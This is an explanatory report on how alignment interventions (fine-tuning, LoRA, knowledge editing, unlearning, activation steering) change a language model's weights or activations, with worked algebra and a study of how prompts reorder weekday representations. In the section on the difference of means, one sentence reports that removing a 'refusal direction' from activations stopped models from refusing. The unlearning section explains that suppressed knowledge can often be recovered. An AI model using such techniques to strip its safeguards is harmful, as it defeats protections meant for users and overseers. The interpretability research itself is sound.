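# What a language model stores and what it computes in context: which of the two alignment interventions change

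## Weights, embeddings and activations, and what it means to change each

A large language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or word piece. Training sets the model's weights, which are the numbers (often billions of them) that it applies to every input. When the model processes a prompt, it also computes temporary numbers called activations. Alignment methods are meant to make models behave as their developers and users intend. Some change the weights by training them further, overwriting a single fact or trying to delete a body of dangerous knowledge. Others change the activations while the model runs and leave the weights as they are.

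Any of these interventions may change the model's answers, but a different answer does not show whether the intervention changed what the model has stored or only how the model uses it on a given input. Stored structure here means the facts, concepts and relations that the weights encode regardless of the prompt. In-context computation is what the model works out from the current prompt and does not keep after that prompt is gone. Telling the two apart requires some knowledge of the arithmetic of a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models.

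### One prompt through a transformer

In *From Parameters to Answers*, Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model with 36 layers, short geography questions. One was "Which continent is Kenya located in?", with an instruction to give only the continent's name. The word "Africa" is not in the prompt, so the model has to supply it from training.

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then looks up a vector for each token, called the token embedding, in a fixed table, the embedding matrix E. "Kenya" gets the same embedding in a geography question as in a travel guide, because the model has not yet used the surrounding text.

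The vectors then pass through the layers, each of which has an attention step and a feed-forward step. Every token position i has a running vector xᵢ, called the residual stream. It starts as the token embedding, and every layer adds its output to it. The notation is slightly simplified from *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024).

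An attention step consists of several heads working side by side. At position i each head computes

Σⱼ aᵢⱼ M xⱼ, summed over the positions j up to and including i.

M is a fixed matrix belonging to the head. The coefficients aᵢⱼ are positive and sum to one. To compute them, the head compares xᵢ with each xⱼ through another fixed matrix, Q, then scales the scores xᵢᵀQxⱼ and normalises them with the softmax function. Most texts call the aᵢⱼ "attention weights", which is misleading because training does not fix them and they differ for every prompt. Attention is the only step that brings in information from other tokens. The model predicts from the vector at the last position of the prompt, which holds nothing about Kenya until some head has copied that information there. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) therefore describes heads as moving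 information from one token's residual stream to another's.

The feed-forward step, or MLP, works on each position separately. It computes W₂ g(W₁x), where g is a simple nonlinear function. Each row of W₁ detects some pattern in x, and when it does, the layer adds the matching column of W₂ to the stream. This is why many researchers look for stored facts in these layers.

After the last layer the model multiplies the vector at the final position by the unembedding matrix U. That gives one score per vocabulary entry, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. (Models also rescale the vectors before each step; the formulas above leave this out.)

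| Step | Fixed by training | Computed for this prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup | embedding matrix E | the sequence of starting vectors |
| Attention | M and Q in every head | the coefficients aᵢⱼ and the head's output |
| Feed-forward (MLP) | W₁ and W₂ | the detector responses g(W₁x) and the layer's output |
| Residual stream | nothing | the vector xᵢ after every layer |
| Prediction | unembedding matrix U | scores and probabilities |

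Embeddings by themselves can hold a good deal of information about a word, but nothing about the sentence it appears in. Elhage and colleagues considered a transformer with no layers, which only embeds a token and unembeds it again. Such a model can learn only which token tends to follow another, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack".

### Why the split is not one of place

A language model computes every activation by applying fixed matrices to vectors that depend on the prompt, so every activation reflects both stored knowledge and the prompt's content. The two are not held in separate parts of the network. Suppose a researcher finds, midway through the network, a direction that separates questions about African countries from questions about Asian ones. The association between Kenya and Africa may have come from the weights, from an earlier sentence in the prompt, or from both,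 and the researcher can't tell which from the vector alone.

Experimenters avoid this problem by controlling which source is available. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, took passages from Wikipedia and tested whether a model could name an entity without the passage. If it could, they deleted the name from the text, so the answer had to come from the weights. Otherwise, they left the name in, so the answer had to come from the prompt. A linear classifier on the activations then distinguished the two kinds of answer with a macro-F1 (an average score over both classes, where 1 is perfect) between 0.935 and 0.958 in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Classifiers given only the text of the passages reached 0.65 to 0.68, so wording accounts for part of the difference but far from all of it. The activations therefore contain information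 about an answer's source, even though that information has no fixed location in them.

Servers keep some activations in a key-value cache for the length of a conversation to avoid computing them again. The literature does not classify these caches consistently. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026) groups them with the weights as "parametric memory", though it notes that they last for a session while an edit to the weights endures. This report counts cached activations as activations, because how long a change lasts matters more than the label when determining what an intervention has changed.

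### The interventions

Most methods fit one of two forms. Either they change a weight matrix,

W' = W + ΔW,

or they change an activation,

h' = h + αv,

where h is a vector at some layer, v a chosen direction and α a number that sets the strength.

Full fine-tuning continues training and can change every weight. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains on example responses, while reinforcement learning from human feedback uses a learned reward instead. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps W fixed and trains an addition ΔW = BA, the product of two thin matrices. Knowledge editing calculates a small ΔW meant to change one fact and little else. This is often a rank-one update, the product of a column vector and a row vector. Unlearning tries to remove particular data, knowledge or abilities from a trained model, usually by further training against them. Steering, the second form of intervention, adds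 a vector v to the activations while the model runs to push behaviour in a chosen direction.

For a matrix with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, a full update ΔW has about 16.8 million parameters, a rank-8 LoRA update has 65,536, and a steering vector has 4,096.

Changing a model's weights can have the same effect as changing its activations. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses one formula for fine-tuning, LoRA and steering, in which a layer's output changes by ΔW·h + Δb. Here h is the layer's input and b is its bias, a constant that the layer adds to its output and that is itself one of the weights. A change to the matrix W shifts the output by an amount that depends on the prompt, because h does. Steering is the case where ΔW is zero, so a steering vector gives the same shift every time. Someone could therefore save a steering vector into the bias and ship the result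 as a new model, which would behave identically to the original model steered at every token position.

Weight changes and activation shifts can only partly imitate each other. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compares small changes of each kind in an MLP. Shifting the activations that enter the MLP can imitate the effect of small changes to its weights, except for the change to the output matrix. Adding the shift after the MLP accounts for that change as well. But new MLP weights cannot rescale the residual stream that passes alongside the MLP, and a shift applied after the MLP's output has joined that stream cannot treat the two separately. The paper's trained form of steering, in which the shift may depend on h, came within 0.2 to 0.9 per cent of the accuracy of full fine-tuning while training 0.04 per cent as many parameters.

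In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) illustrate the remaining difference by comparing the weights to a landscape of possible behaviours and the activations to a path through it. Fine-tuning reshapes the landscape, while steering bends the path. They rate steering as easy to reverse and full fine-tuning as hard to reverse. That is right for someone who has only the changed model, but anyone who kept the old weights can go back to them, and removing a LoRA addition restores the original exactly.

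### The measuring tools

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property off the activations h by computing w·h + b and checking the sign. High accuracy shows that the property is linearly decodable at that layer, but it is weaker evidence than it seems for anything more. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) fed two hidden variables through a network with random, untrained weights, and from a width of about 100 units a linear readout recovered both almost perfectly. The random network differed from a trained one in the share of the activations' variance that the two variables explained, which was about 0.2 at random and 0.99 after training with a penalty on large weights. This was a simulation, but a similar problem has appeared in language models. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning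 Mode* (2026), probes distinguished deductive, inductive and abductive problems with 100 per cent accuracy at layer 32, but the separation came entirely from how the tasks were formatted. Control tasks, in which the experimenter trains the same probe on randomised labels, catch some errors of this type.

A linear probe's failure is also ambiguous, because the information may be present in a form that the probe recovers poorly. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a nonlinear probe that recovered sentence structure more accurately than comparable linear ones in several languages.

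A model may also compute something without using it. The "logit lens" applies the unembedding matrix directly to an intermediate vector, skipping the remaining layers. *CoRect* (2026) used it to find that in 282 of 500 cases, the correct answer ranked first at some layer but the model's final answer was different.

The difference of means is the simplest way to find a direction. It is the average activation over prompts that have a property minus the average over prompts that lack it, and it can be used as a probe or a steering vector. Ferrando and colleagues cite an example in which subtracting the mean for harmless instructions from the mean for harmful ones gave a direction for refusal, and removing that direction from the activations stopped models from refusing. However, the difference includes every way the two sets differ on average, not just the intended property. When Wei and colleagues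 replaced Kenya with China, they changed the requested continent but also the country's name and its tokenization, so they had to isolate one component of the difference before testing it.

Activation patching is a causal test. The experimenter runs the model on one prompt, replaces a chosen activation with the one from a run on another prompt, and lets the remaining layers compute from there. In an illustration from Ferrando and colleagues, patching the output of a single MLP changes the prediction from "Italy" to "France". This shows that changing the activation at that place, on that prompt, is enough to change the answer, but not whether the information came from the weights or the prompt. Patching in zeros or noise instead can push the model into states that no real text would produce, and later layers sometimes compensate for the damage, which hides the component's normal role.

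Reading a vector and changing it can give different results within one experiment. Wei and colleagues recorded the vector at the end of the Kenya question, moved it along the isolated direction to the other country's side, and compared the result with eight random changes of the same length. They could read the requested country from the vector in early layers, but changing the vector there had no detectable effect on the answer. In later layers, the same kind of change did alter which continent the model named.

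### Suppression and removal

"Change" can refer to a model's numbers or to its information or abilities, and the two senses are easily confused. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, and adjusting every matrix that interacts with it to match, would change nearly all the numbers but leave the model's behaviour exactly the same. A prompt can change the answer completely while leaving every weight the same.

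When a behaviour disappears after an intervention, the stored structure behind it may have been suppressed or removed. Suppression leaves the structure in the weights but stops it from affecting the output, whereas removal eliminates it from the weights, so the model would have to learn it again.

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, built a small network in which an encoder compresses 16 features into four numbers and a decoder reconstructs them. Two of the features, A and B, point in opposite directions along one axis. They then trained the network to stop reporting B and measured the effect by AUROC, the chance that an input containing B gets a higher B-score than one without it, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. With the encoder frozen, training lowered the AUROC to 0.505. Restoring only the original bias on the B output, a single number, raised it to 0.815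 on average over 100 networks, so the feature had clearly survived. The recovery was partial: at a threshold giving about 1 per cent false alarms, the restored output detected 35.5 per cent of the inputs that contained B.

When the encoder could train at the same rate as the decoder, restoring the bias had no effect (0.501), and a linear probe's score on the four hidden numbers fell from 0.867 to 0.511. Both versions changed weights under the same training objective and differed only in which weights could change. More flexible predictors could still detect some trace of B in the second version, so it comes close to removing B but does not demonstrate removal.

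Another patch in the same experiment, which took the absolute value of the B-score, also activated the silent output, but the output responded more strongly to A than to B. A stronger output in a recovery test therefore does not prove that old knowledge has come back unless the test includes inputs that should not activate the output.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want a stricter standard than removal as defined here. They would reserve the word "unlearning" for a model that is approximately indistinguishable from one retrained without a specified set of data. In their example, a model trained on unauthorised worked solutions in mathematics no longer reproduces them but keeps the skill it gained from them, so the influence of the data persists. The standard is precise, but it applies only when someone can identify the data in question. It also requires a retrained model for comparison,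 or a good substitute, and either is expensive to produce for a large model. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) adds a middle category, in which the knowledge is weaker inside the model but partly recoverable, and the freed encoder above suggests that real cases will often fall into this category.

For any intervention, we can ask which numbers it changed (the weights, the token embeddings or only the activations of a particular run), whether the old behaviour or knowledge can return, and how much effort that takes. If a rephrased prompt, one restored bias or a few steps of training on unrelated text brings it back, that suggests it was suppressed. If attempts to recover it fail, the evidence for removal is only as strong as the attempts were thorough.

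The last question is whether the effect holds across contexts, and even an unmodified model's answers often change with context. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Cheng and colleagues that used questions six models answered correctly without added text. When a passage preceded the question, whether relevant or not, the models did not give the trained answer in over 60 per cent of cases. Someone who tested the models only with a passage could easily have concluded that they lacked the knowledge.

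## A prompt rewritten as a change to the weights

When a passage placed before a question changes a model's answer, some change to the weights would have produced the same output for that question without the passage. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a transformer block consisting of one attention step followed by one MLP. A prompt and a weight edit can therefore have the same effect on a given query, although only the weight edit persists.

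### The rank-one update

Without the context, the attention step passes some vector a to the MLP at the query's position. With the context it passes a different vector, a'. In a simplified block, where nothing bypasses the MLP, the difference a' − a carries everything that the context contributes. The MLP begins by multiplying its input by a matrix W, so it computes Wa without the context and Wa' with it. To get the second result from the first input, we need a ΔW such that

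(W + ΔW)a = Wa', which means ΔW a = W(a' − a).

Many matrices satisfy this equation, because it only constrains what ΔW does to one vector. Dherin and colleagues choose the one with the smallest Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). To find it, split each row of ΔW into a part parallel to a and a part perpendicular to a. The perpendicular part adds to the norm and contributes nothing to ΔW a, so the smallest solution has none. Every row is then a multiple of aᵀ, and ΔW = λaᵀ for some column vector λ. Substituting this into the equation gives λ‖a‖² = W(a' − a), and so

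ΔW = W(a' − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖².

This is a rank-one update, the form that the editing method ROME uses to overwrite a fact. It exists whenever a is not zero. The rest of the MLP receives the same input as it would with the context, so it produces the same output.

The model never computes ΔW, which is why Dherin and colleagues call the update implicit. Their proof assumes very little about attention or training, so it also holds for recurrent layers and random weights. An untrained network has an implicit update for every prompt but learns nothing useful from any of them, so the existence of ΔW cannot by itself explain how trained models learn a task from examples in the prompt.

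They also show that adding the context one token at a time produces a series of updates with the form of gradient descent, the usual training procedure. As they acknowledge, any series of additive updates has that form for a suitably chosen loss. Their experiments are better evidence of a link with learning. In a transformer trained on linear regression, they fine-tuned the MLP on the examples in the context. The updates from fine-tuning and the implicit updates from the context reduced the test error in similar ways and pointed in similar directions. Successive examples also changed the implicit update less and less when the block used attention, but not when it used a recurrent layer. The experiments all used small networks and one kind of task.

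### Skip connections and missing biases

In a real block the residual stream also runs past the MLP, along what is called a skip connection. The context therefore affects the output by two routes, and ΔW corrects only one of them. Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, worked out both corrections for the standard design, in which the model normalises vectors before each step. Let f and g be the normalised inputs to the MLP without and with the context, and let p and q be the residual stream at the same point before normalisation. Then

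ΔW = W(g − f)fᵀ / ‖f‖² and Δb = q − p,

where b is the bias that the MLP adds at the end. The first correction makes the MLP compute what it would have computed with the context. The second adds the missing difference to the residual stream, so for this query it does exactly what a steering vector would do. The formulas hold at any token position and in any layer. Innocenti and Achour checked them on five-layer transformers trained on linear regression, and only for the generation of a single token.

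Many current models have no biases to change, so in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025) put the second correction in the MLP's output matrix for designs such as Llama and Falcon, and in the vector that rescales the MLP's output for Google's Gemma. They asked Gemma 3 1B for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars from a slightly annoyed robot. They then ran a patched copy without the prompt, recalculating its patches for every token. At 32-bit precision, the copy chose the same tokens as the original. At 16-bit precision, it agreed on 87.5 per cent of them, and a numerically more stable calculation raised this to 100 per cent. Falcon-7B's patched copy matched the original at both precisions.

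Goldwaser and colleagues had to run the original model on the full prompt to calculate the patches, so the patched weights record the result of an in-context computation that has already taken place. The patches also do not show where in the network the context's information belongs, because infinitely many sets of patches give the same output. In principle, patching only the last layer could reproduce the effect of the whole context, but rounding errors made this unreliable in practice.

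The equivalence can fail in a block that normalises the MLP's output and has no adjustable scale. The normalisation limits the length of that output, so attention can shift the residual stream by more than any patch to the MLP can offset. Goldwaser and colleagues know of no real model built this way.

### The same update on other queries

For example, let W have rows (1, 2) and (0, 1), and let a = (1, 0) and a' = (1, 1). Then a' − a = (0, 1), W(a' − a) = (2, 1) and ‖a‖² = 1, so ΔW has rows (2, 0) and (1, 0). The original matrix with the context gives Wa' = (3, 1). The updated matrix W + ΔW, which has rows (3, 2) and (1, 1), gives the same output without the context, since (W + ΔW)a = (3, 1).

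For any other input u, the update adds

ΔW u = (aᵀu / ‖a‖²) W(a' − a).

This change moves the output for every input along the same line, by an amount that depends on how much u overlaps with a. The table compares it with adding a constant offset of (2, 1) to the output of W, a simpler change that also works for the first query.

| Input | W alone | W + ΔW | W plus the constant offset |
|---|---|---|---|
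| (1, 0), the original query | (1, 0) | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | (4, 2) |
| (1, 1) | (3, 1) | (5, 2) | (5, 2) |

The input (0, 1) is perpendicular to a, so the update doesn't change its output, even if the real context would have. The output for (1, 1) gets the full shift, even if the context is irrelevant to that query. That shift is correct only if the context would also move this input by (0, 1). Since (1, 1) is also a', the last row shows what happens if someone applies the update and leaves the context in the prompt. The context then counts twice, and the output is (5, 2) instead of (3, 1).

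One fixed update can therefore only approximate a context's effect across many queries. Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, tested this approximation in Gemma 3 1B. For each instruction, they ran the model on example inputs with and without the instruction, averaged the differences a' − a to get one vector, and fitted one matrix by least squares. The average is the constant vector with the smallest squared error over the examples, which gives some justification for the common practice of building steering vectors from a difference of means.

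The patched model added and multiplied short lists of numbers with 100 per cent accuracy without the instruction, as the original model did with it. An instruction to rewrite toxic comments also transferred well. The share of toxic outputs was 6.2 per cent with the patch and 6.7 per cent with the prompt, although the patched model's rewrites were less similar to the reference versions. Accuracy fell from 97.4 per cent with the prompt to 92.7 per cent with the patch in French-to-English translation, and from 79.0 to 47.6 per cent in naming the capitals of countries. Mazzawi and colleagues describe the results on these two tasks as "highly comparable to full prompting", which is hard to accept for the capitals. The model evidently had many of those capitals stored, since it could name them when prompted, but the fixed patch was much worse than the instruction at getting the model to name them.

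They also wrote invented dictionary entries into the weights. Recall was perfect for up to four entries and 91 per cent for 32, but it dropped significantly when the question used a different template from the one used to calculate the patch. The model's access to the information stored in its weights therefore still depended on the wording of the question.

### Steering written into the weights

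The conversion also works in the other direction. Suppose that W is a matrix that writes to the residual stream and that d is a direction of length one. For an input h, the output Wh has a component dᵀWh along d. To multiply that component by 1 + α, we add α times the component back to the output:

W'h = Wh + αd(dᵀWh), so W' = W + α ddᵀW.

This is again a rank-one update, with column d and row dᵀW. For the example matrix, with d = (0, 1) and α = 1, W' has rows (1, 2) and (0, 2). The output for the input (0, 1) changes from (2, 1) to (2, 2). Amplification only scales the component an output already has along d, so the input (1, 0), whose output has no such component, still gives (1, 0).

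No change to a weight matrix W can reproduce ordinary steering, which adds the same vector αd whatever the input h is. Changing W by ΔW adds ΔW h, which doubles when h doubles. The steering vector therefore has to go into a bias, and a model without biases needs one added.

Whether someone can undo the amplification from the edited matrix alone depends on α. For any value except −1, a person who knows d and α can recover the original exactly:

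W = (I − (α/(1 + α)) ddᵀ)W', where I is the identity matrix.

At α = −1 the edit deletes the component along d from this one matrix, and the lost row dᵀW can't be recovered from what remains. This doesn't necessarily remove it from the model, because the detectors in the first MLP matrix are unchanged and other layers may write along the same direction.

*Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) derives this form of update from two requirements. The edit should change the output only along the steering vector v, which fixes the column as v. It should also act most strongly on the inputs for which the component already writes along v, which gives the row direction Wᵀv. The method then sets a separate strength for each attention head and MLP neuron, according to how closely its average output aligns with v, and skips those with weak alignment. At matched performance on other tasks, the edited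 models beat the best steering baseline by 17.2 per cent on safety, 9.8 per cent on truthfulness and 12.2 per cent on shortening the model's reasoning. The edits are more selective than the original steering because their effect varies with the input and the component.

An edit of this kind may remain in the weights after the behaviour it was meant to produce has disappeared. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) reports that steering written into the weights stayed there through further training, even in runs where the steered behaviour reverted.

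### Where steering can match fine-tuning

A shift before the MLP misses fine-tuning's change to the output matrix, and the algebra of Adila and colleagues shows why. For the MLP W₂ g(W₁h), write m for g(W₁h) and D for the diagonal matrix of the slopes of g at that point. Small changes to the weights then alter the output by about

ΔW₂ m + W₂ D ΔW₁ h,

while a small shift δ to the input alters it by about

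W₂ D W₁ δ.

The shift δ reproduces the second term of the fine-tuning change if W₁δ = ΔW₁h. The first term, ΔW₂m, is harder to reproduce because δ can affect the output only through the old W₂. Adila and Cooper point out in *Activation Steering vs. Finetuning* that the shift cannot reproduce any part of ΔW₂m outside the range of W₂. The match would also have to hold for every token.

A shift after the MLP avoids this problem if it can vary freely with the input, but it leaves out the part of the residual stream that bypasses the MLP, which fine-tuning may have changed through attention. In a small Llama model, the MLP's output was 40 to 70 per cent as large as the whole block's, depending on the layer. Adila and colleagues treat this as a limit on how much of fine-tuning's effect a shift at this site can cover. But these percentages compare the sizes of outputs, so they are only indirect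 evidence of how much fine-tuning changes each part.

Because a shift after the block cannot treat the two parts separately, the paper asks how well a linear shift at this site can copy a linear shift based on the MLP's output alone. The smallest possible relative error is

Σᵢ wᵢ sin²θᵢ.

Each weight wᵢ is the share of the target shift that lies along one of its main directions. The angles θᵢ measure the difference between how the target shift and the block's output vary across the data. If the two vary in the same way, the error is zero. Otherwise, part of the target shift is lost at the later site.

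The paper's input-dependent shift, which nearly matched full fine-tuning, has the form BAh, where B and A are thin trained matrices, so it is close to adding a new weight matrix at every layer. Fixed vectors averaged between 1.7 and 4.7 percentage points below full fine-tuning over six tasks in the four models tested, but the gap varied a good deal by task. On WinoGrande, which tests working out what a pronoun refers to, fixed vectors brought Llama-3.1-8B to 86.6 per cent, against 86.4 for full fine-tuning. On ListOps, which requires evaluating long nested expressions, they brought Qwen 3 4B to only 65.3 per cent, against 77.1. Fixed vectors therefore recover most of the accuracy of fine-tuning, but on some tasks the shift has to depend on the input. Two models with similar accuracy may still give different answers, and the derivation covers only small changes.

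*Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) reports a similar pattern for reinforcement learning on mathematics. Trained steering vectors performed nearly as well as full fine-tuning in most combinations of model and dataset, and LoRA closed the remaining gaps. The paper presents this as evidence that the original models could already solve the problems. That conclusion depends on its working assumption that a steering vector can only amplify features the network already has. The assumption is plausible but not obvious, since a shift at one layer changes what all the later nonlinear layers compute.

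Training a steering vector and training a bias can also produce different solutions. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) shows by derivation that a vector added to the residual stream and a bias inside the layer generally receive different gradients, so training moves them in different directions.

### Telling storage from computation

In the worked example, the output (3, 1) can come from a context, a changed matrix or a constant offset, and the output alone doesn't show which. When the query is run again without the context, the output returns to (1, 0) if the context was responsible and stays at (3, 1) if the changed matrix or the offset was. Testing the input (0, 1) then distinguishes the changed matrix from the offset. These tests show how the change behaves but not how it was implemented. An offset may be a steering vector added at run time, a bias saved in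 the model or, as a later section describes, the effect of a LoRA update.

Researchers disagree about what else the equivalence implies. Dherin and colleagues suggest that steering vectors and rank-one edits act on the same mechanism that a model uses to adapt to its context. Goldwaser and colleagues note that being able to compress a context into weights does not show that the model runs a learning algorithm. The algebra supports this more cautious reading, because it guarantees a matching update for any prompt and any weights, so finding one is not evidence about the mechanism. Evidence for a shared mechanism would have to come from interventions inside the network.

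*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) describes one such intervention. The experimenters added a steering vector at one layer and subtracted it at a later one, leaving in place whatever the layers in between had computed from it. If the model had quickly turned the vector into some other representation of the task, the effect should have survived the subtraction. They tested seven effective steering directions in each of two models, a Qwen and a Llama, on simple word tasks. In all fourteen cases, the task-specific effect disappeared unless the subtraction came late in the network, at around layers 22 to 24 in Qwen and 18 to 25 in Llama. The effect therefore depended on the added vector remaining present through most of the network.

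## Days of the week put in a new order by the prompt

In many language models, the activations for the seven days of the week lie roughly on a circle, in calendar order. The models learned that order from their training text. A prompt can give the days a different order, and researchers can then check whether the activations rearrange to match. The weights stay fixed, so the experiment tests how far in-context computation can override stored structure.

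### The stored ring

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found circular representations of weekdays and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. To test whether models use them, they gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They used a probe to locate the circle in the activation at the word "Monday", then moved that activation to another day's place on the circle and set everything outside the circle to its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. GPT-2 also has a weekday circle but answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, against 31 for Mistral, so the circle alone does not enable a model to do the arithmetic.

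Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B answers these questions by ordinary addition rather than by moving round the ring. To find the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When they transferred the relevant part of the activation from a month question into a plain addition problem, the model gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60 per cent of cases. The ring seems to identify the starting month. The addition takes place at the last token, where no clear ring for the answer appears until several layers later.

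In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) conclude that Llama-3.1-8B has seven separate states for the days, which happen to sit in a circle. Engels and colleagues had noticed that the phrase "very late on Monday" shifts Monday's activation towards Tuesday, which suggested that the ring represents time continuously. When Gupta and colleagues repeated the test with clock times, the shifts were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days lie about 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's prediction of an event's hour by less than 0.02 hours.

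### How much of the ring is in the embeddings

A ring can arise in fixed word vectors, before any context comes into play. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why. Take a 12 × 12 table that records how much more often than chance each pair of months appears close together in text. If the entries depend only on the number of months between the two, each row is the row above shifted by one place. The main directions of such a table are sines and cosines, and the strongest pair gives month number m the coordinates

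(cos(2πm/12), sin(2πm/12)),

up to a scale factor. These twelve points form a circle. Simple word embeddings trained on Wikipedia showed the predicted shape. It survived even when Karkada and colleagues erased the information about how often months occur with one another, because many other words, such as "ski" and "beach", also carry the season.

The months also form an ordered circle in the small transformer studied in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026). The circle is in the output weights of this two-layer model, which uses the same matrix as its embedding table. It is less certain whether the embeddings of large models contain such a circle. Karkada and colleagues read the activations of Gemma 2 2B only after its first layer, so they did not test its embedding table. Gupta and colleagues found the seven days in calendar order at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B from 2 to 28.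 If the circle is not already in that model's embeddings, the model must produce it by layer 2.

Context can improve the stored shape. In fixed word embeddings, "May" sits off the circle of months because it is also a verb. Given the prompt "The month of the year is May", Gemma 2 2B moved "May" towards its proper place on the circle over successive layers.

### A declared order

David and Fomin (2026), in *Context is King*, told models to use a redefined calendar. In the prompt, they listed the days in a random order, wrote out the full cycle, including the return from the last day to the first, and stated that the normal order did not apply. They then asked a question such as "What is 2 steps after Monday?"

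They measured the result with representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience that compares the distances between activations with the distances that a hypothesis predicts. For each day they asked 36 questions, using six wordings and one to six steps. They recorded the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, three quarters of the way through the network, just before the model began to answer. The average of the 36 vectors is the day's centroid, cᵢ. The centroids share a large common component that hides the differences between them, so David and Fomin subtracted the mean of all seven from each one to get c̃ᵢ. The dissimilarity of two days is then

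Dᵢⱼ = 1 − cos(c̃ᵢ, c̃ⱼ).

The hypothesis gives a second distance for the same pair, which is the number of steps between them round the ring:

Tᵢⱼ = min(|i − j|, 7 − |i − j|).

Here i and j are the days' positions in the order under test. Suppose the prompt gives the order Wednesday, Monday, Friday, Sunday, Tuesday, Saturday, Thursday. Monday and Tuesday are one step apart in the natural week but three in the new order, while Monday and Friday go from three steps apart to one. The RSA score is the Spearman rank correlation between D and T over all 21 pairs of days. It is +1 if the two distances rank the pairs identically and about 0 if they are unrelated.

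David and Fomin used ten scrambled orders for each concept. In Gemma-31B, the days matched the imposed order at +0.87 and the natural order at −0.03. For clock hours, the values were +0.82 and −0.05. The table shows the averages for days and months in seven models.

| Model | Days, natural order | Days, imposed order | Months, natural order | Months, imposed order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-31B | −0.03 | +0.87 | +0.05 | +0.81 |
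| Gemma-12B | −0.03 | +0.81 | +0.14 | +0.54 |
| Gemma-E4B | +0.06 | +0.72 | +0.31 | +0.58 |
| Gemma-E2B | −0.06 | +0.60 | +0.23 | +0.59 |
| Qwen-27B | −0.01 | +0.67 | +0.12 | +0.71 |
| Qwen-9B | +0.44 | +0.10 | +0.19 | +0.60 |
| Qwen-4B | +0.24 | +0.31 | +0.38 | +0.46 |

An eighth model, Llama-3.1-8B, failed to form the new order (0.08). David and Fomin conclude that the order given in the prompt cleanly overrides the natural one only in capable models, but model size only partly explains the results. The smallest Gemma rearranged the days fairly well. Qwen-9B kept the days in their natural order and did worse on them than the smaller Qwen-4B, though it did rearrange the months.

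Two controls show that the high scores are not an artifact of the method. When the prompt declared the natural order instead, Gemma-31B's scores swapped, to +0.87 for the natural order and −0.10 for the scrambled one. David and Fomin scored all 5,040 orders of the days for a scrambled prompt. The imposed order tied for first with 14 others, nearly all of which are the same ring with a different starting point or direction.

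A more serious worry is that the questions create the pattern. At the last token the model is preparing an answer, so the activation may reflect the days it is about to name. To test this, David and Fomin used prompts that only mentioned a day or put it in a short story. In Gemma-31B, the imposed order still scored higher than the natural one, by 0.52 and 0.46, compared with 0.90 for the step questions. The questions may therefore explain part of the effect, but they don't explain all of it.

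### Two orders in one forward pass

Within a single forward pass, Gemma-31B's activations follow the natural order of the days at the day's token, but by the end of the sentence the order imposed by the prompt has replaced it. David and Fomin's standard prompts give the rule before the question, so the natural order persists at the day's token even after the model has processed the new one.

The natural order of the week can still be read a few tokens before the last one, so the score of −0.03 at the last token does not show that the prompt erased it, even temporarily. The same caution applies to any probe trained at one point in a text and used at another, including the probe directions in the next section that reverse during a conversation.

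In ordinary text, the ring fades before the end of the sentence. Gupta and colleagues found that in excerpts from web pages, the weekday ring in Llama-3.1-8B was sharpest at the day token. At later positions its radius shrank to about a tenth of that size, and a classifier could rarely tell which day the text had mentioned. The model needs the day to answer David and Fomin's questions, so it is more likely to carry that information forward. The paper's scores cannot show how strongly it does so, because cosine similarity ignores vector length. A faint ring and a strong one in the same arrangement get the same RSA score.

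### What the model does with the new order

To find out whether the model uses the new order, David and Fomin replaced the activation at the day in the question with another day's activation from the same context. When the question was about Monday and the replacement came from Friday, Gemma-31B answered with Friday's new successor under the redefined calendar and with Saturday under the normal one. Both success rates were 1.00 at the best layers, over 42 ordered pairs of days and two scrambles. A random vector of the same length changed the answer to the expected day at the chance rate of about 0.14.

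This test does not prove that the model computes the order instead of looking it up, although David and Fomin take it as proof. The replacement activation came from a prompt with the same rule, so it may already have contained Friday's new neighbour. The new successor is also the next item in the list, so a model could find it by copying from the prompt without representing a week.

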